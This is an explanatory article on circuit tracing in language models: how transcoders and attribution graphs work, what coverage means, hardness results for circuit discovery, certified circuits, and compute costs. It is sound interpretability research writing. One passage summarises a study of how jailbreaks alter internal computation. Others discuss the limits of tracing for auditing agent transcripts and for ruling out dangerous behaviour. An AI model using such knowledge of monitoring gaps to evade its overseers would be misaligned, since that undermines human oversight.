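# Coverage limits of circuit tracing in language models

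## How circuit tracing works and what coverage means

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output by following the internal steps that produced it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of trained networks. This research exists because developers design a training procedure that sets a network's numerical parameters, rather than writing the network by hand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers can do this without understanding the resulting mechanisms, and that they almost never understand them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen as models grow.

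A successful trace explains one piece of a model's behaviour. For example, researchers have traced how particular models add two-digit numbers, complete an acronym or recall the capital of a state. Coverage usually means how much of a model's behaviour such traces account for, and it depends heavily on what one counts.

### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and outputs new tokens one at a time. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. The two main parts of a layer are attention and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between token positions, so the computation at the end of a sentence can use a word near its beginning. The MLP processes the information at each position separately, using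 many simple units called neurons.

Attention and MLPs take their input from a running total called the residual stream and add their results back to it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) describes this stream as a central communication channel. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

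The network's parameters, or weights, stay fixed after training. Its activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input, which differ from prompt to prompt.

Explaining a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it becomes active for several unrelated things. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

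Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that each tend to be active for one recognisable concept, such as Texas, or for an output the model is about to produce, such as a capital city's name. To find features, they train a second, much wider network to reproduce activations from the model, while a penalty keeps nearly all of the second network's units at zero on any given token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained sets of features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from Anthropic. The largest set has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token.

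People then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but the names can be wrong. In arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues could check features against every two-digit addition problem. They found that a feature they had labelled "a sum ending in 5" was actually for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expected labelling to be harder for fuzzier concepts, such as gradations of refusal.

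### Circuits for a task

A circuit is a set of model components or features, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. One family of methods looks for the circuit behind a whole task. The researcher picks a behaviour, collects prompts that exhibit it, and chooses a measure of success, such as the probability of the right answer. They also represent the network as a graph, often with attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and search for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines this formally, with the whole network as a graph G and the circuit as a subgraph C. C computes a function of its own once the researcher holds everything outside it at constant values.

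The main tool is patching, which means changing an internal activation and measuring how the output changes. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), with an algorithm called ACDC that works backwards from the output. For each connection into a node, ACDC overwrites the activation with a corrupted one, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old. It discards connections that make little difference, then repeats the test on the nodes behind the connections that remain.

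Some researchers replace the original activation with zeros, others with the average over the dataset, and others with the activation from a different prompt. The argument for the last option is that zeros and averages push the model into states it would never reach in ordinary use. For example, to study how a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city, a researcher could run it on a prompt about Dallas while giving one attention head the activation it had on a prompt about Oakland. If the probability of "Austin" falls and that of "Sacramento" rises, the head carries information about the place.

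*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the circuit a search returns depends on how the researcher defines the graph, how the search selects connections, and how the researcher measures faithfulness. For a task circuit, faithfulness means how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the whole model's output. A task circuit identifies components that matter across a dataset, but, as Ameisen and colleagues observe, automated searches of this kind do not determine what those components represent.

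### Building an attribution graph

The other family of methods uses one prompt instead of a dataset and explains one output token in terms of features rather than heads and neurons. It produces an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the core of the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), and Ameisen and colleagues extended it.

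*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the standard worked example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. The output is the same either way, so finding out which happened requires looking inside the model.

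The work starts long before anyone chooses a prompt, with the training of a cross-layer transcoder. This is a network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from sparse features. Write xₗ for the residual stream at layer l and yₗ for the output of the MLP there. The transcoder computes the feature activations aₗ and an estimate ŷₗ of the MLP output as follows:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

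ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Eₗ and the various D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU is a function that sets any value below a threshold to zero. The second line makes the transcoder "cross-layer", because it lets a feature that reads from layer 1 contribute to the estimate at every later layer. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷₗ and yₗ, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. This takes a lot of compute up front, but the same transcoder can then be used for every prompt.

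An alternative that takes less compute is to give each layer its own transcoder, but this produces longer graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this method on the open Qwen-3 models. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to follow, but it misrepresents the original model if that model really does rebuild the concept layer after layer.

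Replacing the model's MLPs with the transcoder gives a more readable stand-in called the replacement model. Its outputs often differ from the original's because small errors at each layer compound. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for the prompt they are studying. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each other position) and the divisors it uses to rescale its activations, then freeze both at those values. At every layer and token position, they also add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. With these corrections, the local replacement model matches all of the original's activations and outputs on that prompt.

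The two models match partly because of corrections specific to one input, so, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, the equivalence holds only for that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. Two models can also agree on every number for one prompt but respond differently when someone perturbs them, which would mean that they work by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how similarly the two models respond to perturbations, a stricter standard than matching the output.

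The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. It includes enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. The graph also has error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP output that the transcoder did not reproduce. An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, and nobody can interpret it.

Freezing the attention patterns and divisors has a purpose: it makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

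A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the linear weight connecting the two. The weight sums all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention, that do not pass through another feature. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. To take invented numbers, let a Texas feature have activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge is then 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5 and an error node adds 0.5, the total input is 4, and half of it comes from Texas. Because attention is frozen, the graph records what information attention moved but not why attention moved it.

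Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix N. The total influence of any node on any other, over paths of every length, is

B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. With these settings the number of nodes typically falls about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and producing something a person can read.

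A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers inspect the features and gather those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal part is irrelevant to this prompt, so researchers put the feature in the Texas group. This grouping takes judgement and labour. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could make all the groupings they needed, although *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the work.

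After grouping, the Dallas graph shows "Dallas" features promoting "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin". The word "capital" promotes a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", without going through "Texas". The two explanations are therefore compatible, since the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

### Testing the graph

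An attribution graph describes the stand-in, so it is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" weakened and "Texas" stayed much the same. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

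They then tested whether they could replace Texas with California. They identified the features that stood for California in the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is". When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because damage to almost any important part of a network can spoil an answer, whereas the swap produced the specific new answer expected if the model first identifies the state. Similar swaps worked with places other than US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

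In these experiments, the researchers hold MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another matches the graph by construction, so this agreement doesn't confirm the graph. Better evidence comes from the indirect effects in later layers and from the change in the model's output, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important check.

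The Dallas trace thus gives good evidence that an intermediate representation of Texas contributed to one answer, but it does not explain how the model stores geographical facts in general. In their section of a multi-organisation review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. To find the general algorithm, researchers have to study many related prompts and work out what they have in common.

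### Three levels of coverage

Coverage is the share of something that an explanation accounts for, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The narrowest kind of coverage is for a single computation. For the Dallas prompt, it is the share of the influence on "Austin" that runs through readable features rather than through error nodes or parts that pruning removed. A trace can have high coverage on this prompt without explaining what the model does on any other.

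A second figure is the share of attempted prompts for which tracing gave a usable explanation. Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This share depends on who chose the prompts and why, and on what counts as usable. A researcher who wants to find one interesting mechanism will be content sooner than an auditor who wants to rule out a dangerous one.

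The widest base is everything the model does, which matters most for safety but is also the hardest to define. "Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas" could count as one behaviour, or as one instance of "recalling facts about places" or "reasoning in two steps". The same traces can therefore cover a high share of behaviours if a researcher defines them broadly, but a tiny share if they are defined narrowly. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report in the joint review that users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for such work, but calculating coverage from that total would require knowing how many graphs were usable and how many behaviours there are.

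A model's possible behaviours are all those it would show on some input, including inputs nobody has tried. A behaviour is traceable if present methods would give a usable explanation of it if applied, and traced if someone has applied them and got one. A behaviour is instrumented if people have set up some internal measurement for it, which may be a trace, a watched feature or a probe. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations and needs little enough compute to run on every input. A behaviour can be instrumented without being explained. Hanna and Ameisen note that probes can pick up information in a model's activations that the model does not use, so a working probe does not prove that anyone understands the mechanism.

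The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how far apart these quantities can lie for one model.

| Behaviours | Invented number |
|---|---|
| Possible | 10,000 |
| Traceable with present methods | 1,500 |
| Tried by researchers | 200 |
| Traced, with a usable result | 60 |
| Instrumented (the 60 traced, plus 90 with only a probe or a watched feature) | 150 |

In this hypothetical example, researchers succeeded on 30% of the behaviours they tried. They traced 4% of the traceable behaviours and 0.6% of all possible behaviours, and 1.5% of possible behaviours have some instrument on them. A paper could report any of these four figures as the model's "coverage". The 30% success rate is twice the true traceable share of 15% because the researchers picked behaviours that looked promising. If they had drawn their 200 behaviours at random from the full 10,000, they could have expected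 about 30 successes rather than 60.

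## What theory proves about the cost of finding circuits

The simplest way to find the smallest circuit for a task is to test every candidate. Each component of a network is either in a circuit or out of it, so n components give 2ⁿ possible circuits. A computer that tests a million circuits a second would finish a network of 8 components (256 circuits) instantly, but would need about nine years for 48 components and about 150 million years for 72. The 235 features active on an average token in Claude 3.5 Haiku give about 5 × 10⁷⁰ possible circuits.

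A problem can have a large number of candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. The number of routes between two cities also grows exponentially with the size of the road map, but navigation software finds the shortest one quickly because it can rule out most routes without examining them. Computational complexity theory studies whether a problem has a shortcut like this.

### Which circuit questions are hard

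Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation it takes to find circuits in MLPs, with each neuron as a component. Their results also bear on neuron-level searches in language models, which contain MLPs. They replaced the loose idea of "finding a circuit" with precise problems, called queries. A query can be local, covering only given inputs, or global, covering every possible input.

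For example, the local query for a sufficient circuit takes a network M, an input x and a size limit u. The task is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on x without the other neurons, so that C(x) = M(x).

Many of these queries are NP-hard. An algorithm that solved any NP-hard query in polynomial time (growing as n², say, rather than 2ⁿ) would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of well-known problems for which none has been found. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithms exist.

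| Query | What it asks | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which few neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation | Which few neurons change the output when removed? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | Which few neurons change the output when held at a set value? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Which few activations, copied from one input's run, carry its output over to other inputs? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
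| Necessary circuit | Which few neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Concept neurons | Which neurons are active for one set of inputs and not for another? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron known to be indispensable? | Polynomial time | Open |

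An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed answer is quick to check. Checking a local sufficient circuit only requires running it on the given input and comparing outputs. Checking a global circuit requires ruling out a disagreement on every possible input, which is itself a hard problem. This is why the global version is in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

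Engineers have spent decades improving SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Researchers can efficiently translate the local query into such a formula, but they can't do the same for the global query unless the two classes turn out to be the same.

Limiting some feature of the network or circuit could still make a query manageable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the fast-growing part of its running time depends only on a parameter that can be kept small. For example, 2ᵏ × n steps is about a billion when k is 10 and n is a million, whereas 2ⁿ steps would be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search for sufficient circuits almost certainly has no algorithm of this kind when the parameters are the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, its largest weight, or the size and depth of the circuit itself. Restricting the search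 to shallow networks or small circuits therefore doesn't remove the difficulty. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose even five neurons from 10,000. The robustness query, however, is tractable when the set of neurons being tested is small.

Most of these queries remain hard even if a nearly smallest circuit is good enough. For sufficient, ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues ruled out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and schemes that can come within any chosen percentage of its size. They also ruled out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail or run slowly. Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, so there is no easy way to calculate how likely a search is to find one by chance.

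A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because only one of its components has to be necessary. If components are removed one by one in a fixed order, the network works at the start and is broken by the end, so at some point removing one more component causes the failure. Binary search finds such a point by removing the first half of the list, then removing more if the output is preserved and fewer if it isn't. For 72 components this takes at most seven tests. The resulting circuit works and contains one component it can't do without, but it may also contain any number of superfluous ones.

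Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look like the ideal circuit on the inputs tested but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

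### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also prove things about the particular circuit that a search returns. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan certify that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. For given inputs x₁ to xₖ, the guarantee is

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within ε of some xⱼ

where f_G is the network's output, f_C is the circuit's and δ is the tolerated difference. For an image, "within ε" means that no pixel value changes by more than ε.

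To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so both receive the same input. They then run a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs, on the combined network. The verifier tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most δ for every input in the region. The search starts from the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier certifies the remaining circuit. They also certify circuits under patching, which requires the circuit's output to stay within δ of the full network's when the removed components are set to activations they could take on any input in the region.

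The networks were four small image models with 8 to 72 components each. The components were neurons in one network and convolutional filters (units that detect a local visual pattern) in the other three. Only 19% of the circuits from an ordinary sampling-based search met the guarantee on a digit classifier with hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons, and 46.5% did on the 72-filter network. The certified circuits always met it and were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 on the digit classifier. However, certifying each circuit took about ten minutes on the digit classifier and about 50 minutes on the 72-filter network, while the ordinary search took less than a second.

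The size of the region also matters. An ε of 0.01 around a picture of a seven covers nearly identical pictures, but not sevens in other people's handwriting. Raising ε to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit to about 29 neurons, which is most of the network. A guarantee over a wide enough region can therefore require a circuit that includes almost the whole network and so explains little.

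A guarantee of agreement does not ensure that a circuit is as small as it could be. For example, a network might compute x + r − r with a separate component for each term. Removing either r component alone changes the answer, so a search that tests one removal at a time keeps all three, although x alone gives the same answer. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván describe a similar problem with a published set of tests, which can accept a circuit as minimal even when it contains a smaller circuit that also passes.

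Hadad, Katz and Bassan prove that a greedy search that removes components one at a time leaves no superfluous subset if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. This condition holds for some combinations of their input and patching guarantees. Under the same condition, they can also put a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit by finding small sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. Every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each of these sets, so it must be at least as large as the smallest collection with a component from every set. In some runs the greedy search found a circuit of this size, so no smaller faithful circuit exists.

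Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that reaches a language model, GPT-2 Small, by promising something different. They certify that the circuit would stay the same if someone made a few changes to the dataset used to find it. Their method deletes examples at random, runs an existing search on what remains, and repeats this many times. A component counts as in or out only if more than a share τ of the runs agree, and the method otherwise abstains. If each example has probability p of deletion, the decision holds, with a stated statistical confidence, for any

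r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. On language tasks the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with the same or better accuracy. This is a guarantee of stability, though, and a search could return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an understanding of the mechanism to prove how accurate a whole model is, whereas the guarantees so far compare a circuit with its network. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ sequences (about 17 million) proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as models and inputs get larger.

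The researchers found that the attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. They used this to prove that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it is right on all the sequences built from them. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to 64³. They shortened the proof further by grouping all sufficiently small numbers and assuming the worst case among them, which reduces the order to 64².

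| Proof | Approximate computation (operations) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Test every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the model | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers and assume the worst | 2 million | 70.2% |

Proof length means the computation needed to produce the bound. Shorter proofs give looser bounds because the researchers have to assume that every part they simplified or left unexplained does as much damage as possible. A more faithful explanation limits how much damage those parts could do. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length that relied on a simplified account of attention, and obtained tighter bounds for the models that the account fitted better.

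Their main obstacle was that small errors add up. When they approximated several matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total, which made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice. If so, a deep network could be well understood in the ordinary sense and still have no short proof of its accuracy.

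Later work extended the method to harder components, but not to large models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines one-layer transformers that add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59. It shows that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing one rectangle under a curve, and uses this to bound the MLP's error without running it on every pair of numbers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation gave a proof that was three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier explanations of the same kind of network had looked plausible but gave no useful bound, which revealed gaps in them.

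A proof can also establish a narrower property than accuracy. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) present an algorithm that can prove that a given text fixes a model's output regardless of what text, up to a set length, is added after it. They tested it on a single-layer transformer.

Other researchers have turned from proof to estimates. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights by tracking the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. On MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than running samples through the network. But those networks had random weights, and the method would have to account for the structure that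 training creates. *AlgZoo* is a collection of models trained on simple tasks, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters. The Alignment Research Center reports that it fully understands the smallest of these models it has studied but not the largest.

### Worst cases and good-enough circuits

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If the usual assumptions hold, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks may be unlike any that training produces. SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers handle many large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find, though they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

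Their queries are also stricter than the questions researchers usually ask. They require the circuit to match the network's output, whereas practical searches accept a small difference. Adolfi and colleagues leave the effect of allowing that difference to future work. Attribution graph methods don't search for the smallest sufficient set of neurons, and they build and prune a graph in polynomial time. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of model locations searched. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because a fast method can return a useful circuit without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

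One can therefore reply that good-enough circuits suffice in practice. Experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) give this reply some support, since several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. If there is no unique circuit to find, there is no special reason to treat the smallest one as the real mechanism. The paper also discusses a pragmatic view, on which an explanation has to predict the model's behaviour or allow someone to change it. Published circuits vary in how well they meet such standards. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested six and found that those discovered in trained transformers met the ideal criteria to varying degrees, while those that researchers had built in by hand met them well.

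The reply is convincing when someone can check the result directly, as with the interventions on the Dallas prompt, where a few extra parts in the circuit would matter little. It is much weaker for a claim about all inputs, such as the claim that none will trigger a dangerous behaviour, because a circuit that is good enough on the tested prompts can't establish that the claim holds for the rest.

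## What tracing costs in practice

Even finding a good-enough circuit takes computing time and researchers' time. Attribution graphs require a replacement model, which only has to be trained once, but each graph takes computation to build and time to read. This repeated work matters most for coverage, because tracing ten times as many behaviours means building and reading ten times as many graphs.

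### Training the replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computation it would take to train cross-layer transcoders for two of Google's open models. In the table, a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and an H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | FLOPs | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
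| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |

The hours are calculated for chips running at half their peak speed. At an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour, the two runs would cost about $630 and $11,500.

The larger transcoder needs 18 times as much computation, although Gemma 2 9B has only about four times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. It has more features and trains on more text, and each feature also takes more parameters because the model is wider and has more layers. The number of layers matters because a feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, a feature in layer 1 needs L of these vectors and a feature in the last layer needs one. With N features in each layer and a residual stream of d numbers, the totals are

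encoder parameters = NdL

decoder parameters = Nd(L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = NdL(L + 1)/2

A set of per-layer transcoders needs NdL decoder parameters, where N is the number of features per layer, d is the width of the residual stream, and L is the number of layers. A cross-layer transcoder needs about L/2 times as many, so doubling the model's depth roughly quadruples the size of the decoder if N and d stay the same. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, so a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features in total has about 67 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the model itself.

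Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same amount of training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others, because they need fewer features overall. They also calculated that software that skips inactive features could cut the computation by a factor of up to L/2, though they had not built it.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open-source library, described in *CLT-Forge*, that includes a version of this shortcut. They used the library to train a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, on 300 million tokens of text. The transcoder has 65,536 features per layer, or about a million in total. Training took 17 hours on a machine with eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours.

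That transcoder has about 20 billion parameters by the formulas above. If the run went through the text once, it needed about a tenth of the computation that Ameisen and colleagues estimated for Gemma 2 2B, but it took almost two-thirds as many H100 hours. Real training runs can therefore be much slower than the assumed half of peak speed.

Memory and storage can limit tracing as much as computing time does. Large transcoders don't fit on one GPU, so Draye and colleagues had to divide the features among several. They also recorded the activations of every layer in advance, which would have taken about 20 terabytes. Storing the numbers at lower precision and compressing them reduced this to about 4 terabytes. Even with these savings, they describe cross-layer transcoders as resource-intensive to train and analyse.

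Limited memory can leave most of a model untraced. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied how jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, change the computation inside Llama-2-7B-chat. The model has 32 layers, but memory constraints limited their main graphs to layers 0 to 5. Their analysis of the activations suggested that safety-relevant computation continues in later layers. They later trained transcoders for all 32 layers, but repeated the analysis only on layers 0 to 15, half the model.

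Once someone has published a transcoder, other researchers can use it without training their own. But each new model needs a new transcoder, and transcoders for larger models need more features and more training text. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, was trained on about 16 billion tokens, more than five times the estimate for Gemma 2 9B.

Another option is to trace the model's own neurons, which requires no replacement network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual view that neurons are too polysemantic for this. The paper compares neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce a model's activations from a small number of active features. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for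 the verb form that agrees with the subject. The neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features.

This result came partly from measuring the neurons before the MLP mixes their contributions into its output. Earlier comparisons had measured the output itself, and the change made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Tracing neurons also avoids error nodes, because it uses no replacement model that could fail to reproduce the original.

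Reading the results takes time, which offsets some of the saving. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers manually selected 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Computing a graph

Once the transcoder exists, building a graph mostly means running backward passes. Each backward pass starts from one chosen number inside the model and computes how strongly each earlier number influenced it. The algorithm runs one pass for every active feature and output token in the graph, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of active features.

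Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active features at around a hundred per token. A 20-token prompt therefore has about 2,000 active features, and tracing it takes one backward pass for each, plus up to ten for the output tokens. By the same calculation, a 10,000-token transcript, such as the record of an AI agent's work on a programming task, would take about a million backward passes.

| | 20-token prompt | 10,000-token transcript |
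|---|---|---|
| Active features | 2,000 | 1 million |
| Backward passes for one output token | About 2,000 | About 1 million |
| Possible edges between features | About 2 million | About 500 billion |

At two bytes each, 500 billion edges would take up a terabyte.

An auditor may want to explain every token the model wrote in the 10,000-token transcript. Later tokens cannot change earlier activations, so the edges into a feature at the 300th token are the same whether the auditor is explaining the 301st token or the last one. The algorithm can therefore compute each feature's edges once and reuse them. If the model wrote the whole transcript, this takes about a million passes for the features and up to 100,000 for the output tokens. Rebuilding the graph from scratch for each token would take about 5 billion.

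Each pass has to run back over all the text before its starting point, so counting passes understates the difference between short and long texts. A pass covers about 10 tokens on average for the short prompt and 5,000 for the transcript. The transcript needs 500 times as many passes, and each covers 500 times as much text, so the total work is up to 250,000 times as large.

Pruning doesn't reduce the computation needed, because it removes nodes and edges only after the algorithm has computed them. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use adaptive construction instead. The algorithm starts at the output and computes only the edges leading directly into it. It then picks the features that appear to influence the output most, computes the edges into those, updates its estimates of influence and repeats. It stops after exploring a set number of nodes.

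The number of passes then depends on this limit rather than on the length of the text. With a limit of 5,000 nodes, explaining one token at the end of the transcript would take about 5,000 passes, or 0.5% of the full million. But the graph is less complete, because the algorithm treats every unexplored node as an error node. The saving also shrinks as more tokens are explained. Explaining all 10,000 tokens separately at 5,000 passes each would take 50 million passes, far more than computing every edge once and reusing it.

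Adaptive construction is therefore most useful to someone who already knows which few tokens to explain. Tools that need less compute, such as probes, could help choose them.

The neuron method reduces the number of passes in a similar way. Its scoring technique, RelP, treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, so a single backward pass can estimate every neuron's importance to the output. The more common technique, integrated gradients, took ten passes in the same experiments. Before testing connections between neurons, Arora and colleagues kept only the top thousand neurons, which left up to 500,000 possible edges per example. Their software computes gradients one after another, which leaves much of the GPU's capacity idle, so better engineering could make it faster.

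### Reading a graph

Once a graph exists, someone has to label its features and group them into supernodes. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate that a full annotation takes one to two researcher-hours. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of graphs are satisfying. At that rate, if the rest take just as long to read, each usable explanation takes four to eight hours. Reading one graph for every token of the 10,000-token transcript would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours, or five to ten years of full-time work.

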